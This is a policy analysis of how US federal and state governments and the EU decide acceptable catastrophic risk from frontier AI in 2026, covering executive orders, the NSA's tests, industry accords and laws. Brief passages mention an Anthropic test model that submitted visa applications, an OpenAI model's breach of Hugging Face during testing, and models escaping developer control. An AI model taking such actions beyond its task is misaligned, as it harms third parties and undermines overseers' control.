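The White House can affect when an AI model comes out, who gets it first and whether it stays available without publishing how much risk it considers acceptable. In 2026 the Trump administration set up classified testing by executive order, made Anthropic suspend access to a model, signed an accord with six companies and gave a new task force 120 days to report on AI.

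### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for AI models and a voluntary framework through which developers could submit models for those tests. Less than two weeks before signing it, Trump had postponed a White House ceremony because of his concerns about a similar policy, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

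The tests cover only advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but could not break into a computer network would fall outside the process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects secret government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director first consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director. The order gives a smaller, consultative role to the Commerce Department's standards institute, CAISI's parent body, and doesn't mention CAISI.

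A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order sets no minimum length for the government's access and no interval between release to the partners and release to the public.

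| Part of the process | What the order states | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | They measure advanced cyber capabilities | Their content, which is classified |
| Coverage | The NSA director decides | The threshold |
| Government access | Up to 30 days, by agreement | The detailed terms, including how officials may use the model |
| Trusted partners | Government and developer select them | The criteria for selection |
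| Unacceptable result | Nothing | Whether any result would count as one |

The order covers models that reach a capability threshold. When a model reaches it, the government asks to see the model early. This doesn't trigger stronger safeguards or a halt, as reaching a threshold in the companies' safety frameworks does. Suppose the NSA found that a model could break into every network in its tests. The model would certainly be covered, and the agency could share its assessment with the developer, but the order wouldn't require either of them to do anything more. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

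Early access can still reduce the risk. In the invented cyber example from the previous section, an attacker had a 0.15% chance of success when defenders stopped 90% of intrusions. If a month's head start let defenders stop 95%, that chance would halve to 0.075%. The order also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, and it directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for defence.

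The government would have halved the residual risk to 0.075%, but the developer would decide whether that was low enough when it released the model.

#### Gaps in coverage

The process depends on developers taking part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria for coverage are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the dangers. Thirty days would be enough to run existing tests, but not to build a new one as elaborate as UK AISI's Zero Energy network, which took five months.

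Staff may also be scarce. The order calls for hiring more cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme launched the previous December. Defense One (2026) reported that the programme had hired only ten people by late May.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the framework as voluntary in form but with "mandatory implications". This is plausible partly because the government is a large potential customer. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A developer that wants to supply those models has a reason to cooperate with the NSA's tests even though it can legally refuse.

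### A framework the public cannot read

According to Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026), the new process was taking shape by August, but many of its details were still confidential. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework and argued that the government should also develop it transparently (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

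Some of this secrecy is justified. Detailed results can help attackers, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on a known test, and developers want to protect their designs. These reasons apply much less to the rules for choosing partners or to a statement of what the government would do after a bad result.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have government contracts and secure facilities, and they don't depend on money from the developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants the standards institute to publish criteria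 for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does.

A second assessor could correct an NSA error about what a model can do. For example, it might find that the NSA's tests used too little computing power and made a dangerous model look weak. But the public would not learn from its work how much risk the government accepted.

The NSA's own interests make the outside check more valuable. The Congressional Research Service notes that early access lets agencies examine a model's uses in offensive and defensive cyber operations. A model that can break into well-protected networks would be dangerous if criminals had it, but it would also help the NSA gather intelligence from foreign networks. The NSA might reasonably want such a model to exist and to be available to its own staff, but to as few other people as possible. That policy could be defensible, but it would reflect the agency's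 intelligence needs as well as the risk to the public.

### The suspension of an Anthropic model

The order rules out licensing only under its own section on frontier models, and a later section preserves the powers agencies already have by law. A developer can therefore still face a compulsory measure under another law, whether it declines the voluntary tests or completes them.

According to a Congressional Research Service briefing of 9 July, the administration required Anthropic to "suspend access to a frontier AI model showing advanced cyber capabilities". The briefing doesn't give the date of the suspension, its legal basis or how it ended. It treats the suspension as a different approach from the voluntary order and suggests that Congress consider how the two fit together.

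A government that can suspend a model has more influence than one that only tests it. The power to suspend is at least the fourth degree of involvement, in which an outsider can insist on agreement. Yet the suspension alone reveals very little about the government's risk tolerance. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials allow a model that adds 0.3 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack and suspend one that adds 0.5 in 1,000. Someone who knew both estimates could infer that the limit lay between them, but only if officials acted because of the risk and not because of a dispute about something else, such as the government's own access to the model. Outsiders can't make this inference when the estimates are secret.

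Other developers also have to guess what would provoke a suspension. A cautious developer that believes the government's limit lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 might keep its added risk under 1 in 10,000, while a bolder competitor might go up to 1 in 1,000. The same unstated limit would then allow the bolder company ten times as much risk, and the cautious one would bear more of the burden.

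The possibility of suspension might lead some companies to submit their models for the voluntary tests early, to find out whether officials object before customers depend on the product. Other companies might avoid showing an unusually capable model to a government that could take it off the market. Officials could make early testing more attractive by saying in advance which results would lead to a suspension and how a company could get it lifted.

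### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which have both published safety frameworks, did not sign.

The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor is meant to find problems that a company's staff miss or hide, so that directors hear about them from someone other than the managers responsible. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump has called it "morally binding".

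None of these controls sets a level of acceptable risk, and without one an auditor can check only whether a company follows its own rules. A developer with a risk limit of 1 in 1,000 and another with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would both pass the audit if they tested their models carefully, recorded the results and stayed within their limits, even though the first accepts ten times as much risk. Financial auditors can rely on common accounting standards. AI auditors would need a similar standard before readers could learn anything from a clean report about how much danger remained.

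The audits could still be worth having. As the previous sections showed, developers sometimes fail to follow their frameworks, and an auditor with good access could discover this much sooner than the public. The auditor would check evidence and compliance (the second degree of involvement) on behalf of the company's board.

Officials have discussed adding public enforcement. Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office and is a vice chair of the new task force, said on 12 October that auditors could report to corporate boards while the government kept the ability to verify compliance and take action. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* also reports his view that the government should not rely on companies' own accounts of their safety work. However, the officials now responsible for the accord run a working group, and the accord gives them no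 power to penalise a company. A regulator could use existing laws against a developer that, for example, misled its customers, but that would not enforce the accord itself.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Kupor is one of three vice chairs, along with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence.

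*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, so its 120 days run until 12 February 2027. The group can extend this period or pass its functions to a government agency, according to a Wall Street Journal account of the charter cited in the Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Officials cited in the Journal's account, whom the Hindustan Times does not name, said the task force would still rely mainly on industry to manage risk. It is also meant to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response using existing government powers.

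The Super Intelligence Force's final report will go to Trump and his chief of staff. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the report's planned subjects, including AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. The standards for advanced models could include a limit on risk, but the reported subjects don't require one. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited and Stan (2026) relays in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

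#### The commissioned risk report

The task force has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a separate report on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". Its scope is wider than that of the executive order's classified tests, which measure only cyber capabilities. If the council releases its findings, they would add biological misuse to the White House's published thinking.

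David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, co-chairs the council and is an external participant in the task force, so he will help both assess risk and discuss how to respond. An outside review of the council's estimates, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes for the NSA's tests, would help readers separate the risk assessment from the discussion of the response.

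On 8 November the White House still described the report as commissioned, in a statement quoted by the Associated Press. The most visible addition in the meantime was the Justice Department's own task force, announced on 5 November.

#### Whom the task force will consult

According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies. The list includes people a release might harm as well as those who would profit from it. According to the announcement Gold reports, the task force will also engage with frontier developers throughout its work.

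These groups' influence will depend on what the task force asks them. A hospital operator can improve the risk estimate by explaining how long it would take to patch a newly found flaw. To inform the risk tolerance, officials would need to ask the operator what yearly chance of a shutdown would be too high, even if the model that caused it also helped doctors. The task force could ask this by circulating a draft limit before February, so that commenters could argue for a different number or baseline. The US nuclear regulator circulated a draft limit in 1982.

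### Duties for companies and limits on the government

The task force has been more specific about what it expects from developers than about what it may do to them. In the week of its first meeting, its four leaders warned AI companies that delayed notification, inadequate corrective action and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Stan reports that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

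According to media accounts of the charter, however, the task force is still examining whether federal law should require developers to notify the government of such events. Its leaders thus threatened companies over late reports before deciding whether to recommend that reporting be required. As Stan quotes it, the warning includes neither a deadline for reporting nor the consequences of missing it. A developer that wanted to comply would not know whether to report every successful jailbreak, of which there may be thousands, or only those that exposed a serious danger.

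An unclear duty can be a burden even when officials intend to use it sparingly. They could overlook one company's late report and punish another for a shorter delay, and the punished company could not show that it was treated unequally, because no rule defines equal treatment. The companies' main protection would be the laws that limit each agency's powers. Executive Order 14409 adds little. It calls for confidentiality and restrictions on use, but by its own terms it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer that thought the NSA had misused its model would have to rely on some other law or agreement.

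The Justice Department's new group could make prosecution policy more consistent. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a 13 October memorandum that assigns the group to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. The group will also write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct and evaluating companies' compliance measures. If the guidance explains which precautions count in a company's favour, it could influence release decisions as strongly as a formal rule, because lawyers would advise developers to take those precautions.

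The same group will be the department's main contact with the White House task force. At its request, Justice Department offices should notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges or settle a case. This coordination can prevent two offices from making conflicting demands on a company. It also gives officials who are in regular contact with the White House early knowledge of cases against companies whose cooperation the White House wants. The memorandum would be more reassuring if it listed the considerations that may not influence a decision to investigate.

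Democrats in Congress object that the arrangement lacks sufficient backing. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or serve as public relations. Their criticism is compatible with the complaint that the government's powers are too open-ended, because without a statute or a published rule, it can be hard for companies to predict what the government will do and for the public to make it act.

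### The administration's case for flexibility

The administration defends its approach mainly by pointing to foreign competition. The executive order attributes the country's lead in AI partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation." The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents stronger cybersecurity and continued American leadership as goals of the same policy. Clayton argues that coming second would increase known and unknown risks, especially from adversaries, and that being first would make them easier to deal with. Kupor adds that slowing down at home would not stop other countries from advancing.

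This resembles the argument for a marginal-risk clause, applied to a whole country. Suppose that delaying an American model would lower the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by 0.1 in 1,000. If the delay also let a rival state take the lead, and that raised the yearly chance of an equally serious attack by 0.3 in 1,000, an early release would be safer overall, but if the rival's lead raised it by only 0.03 in 1,000, the delay would be safer. The argument therefore depends on the size of the risk from a rival's lead, which Clayton did not estimate in his reported remarks.

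Kupor's point is also a stronger objection to a broad slowdown than to a limit on individual models. Delaying one model's release by a month while its developer repairs a safeguard would harm the country much less than halting research, and the developer could keep using the model internally. A published limit could include an exception for national security, provided officials recorded when and why they used it.

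Flexibility also has practical advantages, since detailed rules about AI tests go out of date quickly. A classified threshold lets the NSA respond to a new kind of attack without waiting for a public rulemaking. Voluntary access lets the government begin testing sooner than if Congress had to pass a law first, and officials can learn from the early cases before they commit themselves. The US nuclear regulator's two-year trial of its safety goals served a similar purpose, but the regulator published the goals first, so outsiders could compare its decisions with them.

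Clayton expects controls on AI to develop through dialogue, as they have in other industries, and has cited the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve discusses risks privately with individual banks and adjusts its supervision to each one. It also publishes the minimum capital that large banks must hold against losses, so banks know the requirement before they are examined.

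## What AI laws and codes say about who sets acceptable risk

Published rules for AI developers also exist in the European Union and several American states, but they mostly direct each developer to write down its own limit on catastrophic risk. Useful points of comparison are who sets the acceptable level, who reviews it, who can reject it, and whether anyone consulted the public about it.

### The EU's Code of Practice

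Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models, meaning risks that could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. It doesn't say how far the mitigation has to go. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory may release a model only after determining that the model's systemic risks are "acceptable".

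Most large developers signed the code in the summer of 2025. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance another way.

#### How a signatory sets the level

The signatory first lists the systemic risks that its model could pose. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. For each of these four, the signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It may add risk estimates to the definition but doesn't have to, so a tier can be a capability threshold with no stated risk tolerance.

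The company then describes the safeguards that each tier requires and explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risks are acceptable, one by one and overall. It also has to justify that method, and to leave a safety margin for three kinds of error:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the tests may have failed to bring out everything the model can do
- users may find ways round the safeguards

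The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. Suppose the invented developer from the first section signs the Code, with the same tolerance of 1 in 1,000 for the added yearly chance of an attack and the same best estimate of 0.5 in 1,000. If it doubles the estimate as a margin, it gets 1 in 1,000, exactly at its limit, and releases the model. If it triples the estimate, it gets 1.5 in 1,000 and has to hold the model back. The developer picks both the tolerance and the margin. A competitor could pick a tolerance ten times stricter, and both companies could present their choices as justified.

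The Code lets companies express the estimate as a label such as "moderate", a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or percentages set against damage in euros. If two companies both accept "moderate" risk, outsiders can't tell whether they accept the same amount.

A signatory need not protect a model's files from theft if anyone can already download a more capable model. This exemption is sensible for a single model, since a thief would gain little, but like the marginal-risk clauses in company frameworks, it makes the standard depend on what other developers have released.

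#### What the AI Office receives

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gets an unredacted copy of each signatory's framework. A signatory must finalise a new framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and send it to the office within five business days of finalising it. The office may have only about a week with it before release.

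The company also sends a report on each model, with a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the size of the safety margin, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen samples from each test, and any available reports by the outside evaluators who took part. A regulator could learn much more from this than from a typical system card.

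Both documents cover outside influence on the decision to go ahead. The framework has to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" governments and other outsiders influence that decision, other than through independent evaluations. A company can comply by stating that no outsider has any influence, as it can under the Seoul commitments, but under the Code that statement goes to an authority that can act on it.

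#### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then tell the developer to comply with its duties, to add safeguards where the evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

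Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office can reject a company's judgement, which is close to the fourth degree of involvement, in which an outsider must agree. The main difference is that a developer doesn't have to wait for approval. It decides the risk is acceptable, reports this and releases the model. The office then has to find fault with the decision, and by that time it may be too late if people can download the model's files.

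The office would also have to explain what the developer had done wrong. If it thought the invented developer's limit of 1 in 1,000 was too loose, it could argue that the company had not mitigated the risk as Article 55 requires. The Code allows this argument because following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But the company could reply that neither the Act nor the Code sets a stricter numerical limit. The Court of Justice of the EU might have to decide, and rulings in a series of such cases could gradually establish a European risk tolerance that no legislature had set.

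#### The consultation on the Code

The drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was unusually open. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead it, and the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter recall nine months of work. According to an online summary of the working groups, more than 1,000 stakeholders took part, including developers, academics, civil society groups and international observers. Participants commented on successive drafts. The Commission issued the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 11 March 2025 and gave them until 30 March to respond through a survey. It also published the text on a website with an explainer and two sets of frequently asked questions.

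Participants were commenting on a procedure. By the third draft, the legal news service Lexis+ (2025) reported, the drafters had removed key performance indicators to give companies more flexibility and asked each company to define its own criteria for acceptable risk. Participants could object to that choice, and some influence at this stage matters more than a comment on any one company's limit. But they had no proposed number to debate, unlike people who commented on the American nuclear regulator's draft safety goals.

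The Code gives the public a small part in risk assessment. Its examples of ways to gather information include surveys, interviews with lay people and community consultations on the effects of models. A company could use these to learn how a wave of fraud harms elderly customers. The commitment on accepting risk lists no such methods, and a signatory doesn't have to ask anyone how much harm they would accept.

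#### Why "acceptable" needs outside guidance

The AI Act uses the word "acceptable" in Article 9, which covers high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) examined this article in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, while the EU was still negotiating it. The Commission's draft required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". Taken literally, that bars companies from considering cost and gives them no point at which they may stop reducing risk.

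European law had already used the same phrase for medical devices, and in 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated it like Britain's ALARP duty, which takes cost into account. The standard's European version then excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Companies still weighed costs against safety, but regulators and patients were less able to see how.

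Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a standard of reasonableness, under which a company would weigh costs and benefits openly. Because these judgements depend on values, they argued, a company lacks the standing to make them alone. They said regulators should give detailed guidance or take part, and the people affected should have meaningful input. The final Act requires risks to be reduced "as far as technically feasible" but still doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

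Their argument concerned individual products, not general-purpose models, but one observation applies directly to the Code. Certifiers of medical devices came to accept "state of the art" safety measures as proof that a manufacturer had done enough. The Code also asks for state-of-the-art frameworks and tests, which pushes weak companies to catch up with strong ones. This doesn't help if the strongest are too lax, as the low scores Stelling and colleagues gave suggest they were in 2025, because a developer can match its best competitors and still accept a risk that most people would refuse.

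### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for the other American laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies get powers to verify the developers' claims.

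Each large developer publishes a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and decides whether to deploy a model. The developer reports serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and sends it regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to follow the framework or making a false statement about risk.

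SB 53 turns a company's promise into a legal duty, which the Seoul commitments could not do, but the company still chooses what to promise. It can loosen that duty by loosening its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general could sue a developer that exceeded its own risk limit of 1 in 10,000, but would have no case under the same rule against one that set its limit at 1 in 100 and stayed within it.

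#### What the definition of catastrophe settles

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful supervision, or escaping human control.

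The figures fix a severity. To see how much they leave open, suppose that three models could each contribute to an incident that kills 60 people:

| Model | Added yearly chance of the incident | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 | 6 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 0.06 |
| C | 1 in 1 million | 0.00006 |

All three models exceed the statute's severity threshold, but the chance of harm is 100,000 times higher for model A than for model C. A court would surely consider A's risk "material" and probably not C's. The statute gives no probability that would decide about B. Even a clear answer would only determine what the developer's framework has to address. Under SB 53, a material risk of catastrophe does not by itself make releasing the model illegal if the company has handled the risk as its framework promised.

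A severity threshold also misses harm spread across smaller incidents. A model that contributed to 20 attacks a year with 40 deaths each would be involved in 800 deaths a year, but no single attack would reach the threshold.

The definition is still useful in practice because it makes OpenAI, for example, consider much smaller disasters than the company's own definition of severe harm covered. OpenAI now has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own risk tiers and a section on deciding whether systemic risks are acceptable. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework covers the company's duties in Europe and California. OpenAI's head of safety systems, security chief and general counsel are among those who can propose changes to it, so the company still controls the level of acceptable risk.

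A company's framework can cover every heading in these laws without making its model safe. In 2025 METR published a sample framework that drew mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53. METR left some sections for companies to fill in, and warned that it did not believe the document would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

#### New York and Illinois

New York came closest to setting an acceptable level of risk in law. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. That phrase contains no number either, but a court could have found a company's tolerance unreasonable even if the company had followed its own rules. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's. The Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives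 developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The Carnegie report lists it and New York's law among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired. The similarity between the three states' laws keeps developers' costs down. But because the states have mostly made the same choice about who sets the risk tolerance, comparing their results will reveal little about the alternatives.

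#### California's next steps

The Carnegie report treats SB 53 as a first step whose main product is evidence. It argues that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work and those who wait may leave people exposed, but that disclosure and incident reports let them learn before they commit themselves. This is a good reason to postpone a numerical limit for a year or two, but a weaker reason to keep the tolerance unstated, because knowing what each company currently accepts would itself be useful evidence. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed company frameworks should be. It could ask every developer to state a likelihood as well as a severity, and leave the number to the company for now.

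Few people seem to work on these rules, judging by the report's list of contributors. Marta Ziosi, one of its authors, also helped draft the EU Code as a vice-chair. Since finishing the report, another author has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, a third has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These people know the subject well, and their moves don't show that anyone biased the analysis, but the moves are a reason to seek comments from people with no prospect of working for a developer or its regulator.

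California has begun to add outside checks through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety and risk, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes both laws and the recommendations Newsom published on 18 November. Verification under SB 813 belongs to the second degree of involvement because the organisations examine evidence.

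The November recommendations go further by having the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all developers. Developers would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. The four outside experts who advised on the report were two university professors, a former White House science adviser and a former technology executive. The proposals need legislation, which would give the public a chance to comment. That legislation would not settle the risk tolerance if the baseline standards were only a list of compulsory tests, because each company could still decide what to do about a bad result.

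### What NIST leaves to each organisation

The best-known federal guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary and applies to any organisation that builds or uses AI. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because the right level depends on the setting and will change over time. NIST adds that policymakers, industries and communities can influence an organisation's tolerance.

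NIST says that development and deployment should stop safely when a system presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic risks. The organisation developing or deploying the system has to decide when its risks are unacceptable.

NIST's position is reasonable for guidance this broad, because no single limit could suit both a shop's chatbot and a hospital's diagnostic tool, and the shop's mistakes mostly hurt the shop itself. The reasoning is weaker for catastrophic misuse, where a handful of companies face the same few dangers and most of the harm falls on people outside those companies.

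State law has the same gap. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, so a company can follow NIST's framework closely and still get no help setting its risk tolerance. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, recommends that NIST or the Frontier Model Forum agree on the most important safety activities and write a detailed catalogue of controls for them. The catalogue would make safeguards easier to compare between companies but would not specify how much residual risk they may leave.

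### Federal proposals to move the decision

Congress has not yet passed a general law on frontier AI. In an August blueprint, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed that developers keep writing their own frameworks and that the federal government hold each one to minimum standards. The group also claimed that the Trump administration was already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", which, if true, means that companies face an official limit they cannot read. A month later, ARI and allies including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen went further in a letter to the Senate, calling on Congress to empower the government, not companies, to set binding safety standards.

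Several bills would let a public body stop an AI model, but they differ in what that body would have to show first. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a bill that relies on incidents, and *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (MeriTalk) describes one that relies on tests before release. Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had also discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

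| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What would have to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | A reported incident outside structured testing |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA), whose recommendations a developer would generally have to carry out before release | A review of up to 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 days |
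| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Evidence of a foreseeable, imminent catastrophe |

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July prompted the Kill Switch Act, but the Act would probably not have covered it. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would in effect choose the acceptable level of risk through its recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, so the public would bear the consequences of an understaffed regulator.

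The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, is closer to California's approach. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, the bill combines transparency, independent audits and incident reporting with an emergency authority. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an audit every year.

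As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to keep state laws that protect people better. This matters for risk tolerances because a federal limit on state rules could block much of what California's advisers now recommend before any state has tried it. Democrats won both houses in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the next Congress may rewrite all of these texts.

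#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has offered members of Congress a draft of its own, based on the company's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). Politico obtained the text, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays the main provisions:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer may pay them if the payment doesn't depend on the result.
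2. If evaluators find an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill, they report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. The department may ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. It cannot do so on its own authority, and no other agency or official may suspend a model at all.
4. The judge decides whether there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The cause must be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

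Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that this language mirrors California's. But the definition determines when a court may act under Anthropic's draft, rather than what a company must write about, as it does in California.

The bill's reach would therefore depend mostly on the word "imminent". In the invented example from the first section, an attack would kill 10,000 people, 200 times the bill's threshold. The model adds 0.5 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, or one extra attack every 2,000 years on average. A judge could easily call that foreseeable but would struggle to call it imminent, so the model would stay on the market even though it exceeds the limit set by the example's public authority. Unless courts read "imminent" loosely, the bill would apply only to models far more dangerous than this one and would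 leave developers to choose their own risk tolerance for the rest.

The 72 hours also start late, so an evaluator who notices a danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it. Evaluators who depend on developers for their income may be slow to conclude that a catastrophe is imminent, even if no single payment depends on what they find.

A court has one clear advantage over the Trump administration's present methods, which is that judges normally explain their decisions in public, so other developers and the public could learn from each case where the limit lies. Anthropic has its own reasons to want courts involved. CNA reports that in June the US government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and under the draft no official could have done that without a judge. The draft would also override state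 rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it offered more than other leading developers had, but was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that on 30 November he outlined legislation with compulsory risk assessments before training, a government power to block models that fail independent tests, and safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models. If a public body wrote those thresholds, this would be the fifth degree of involvement, in which an authority sets the level in advance. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for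 humans to control. Such a ban would also set a risk tolerance, at or near zero, for one class of system.

#### A public hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, would take the choice of thresholds away from companies. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

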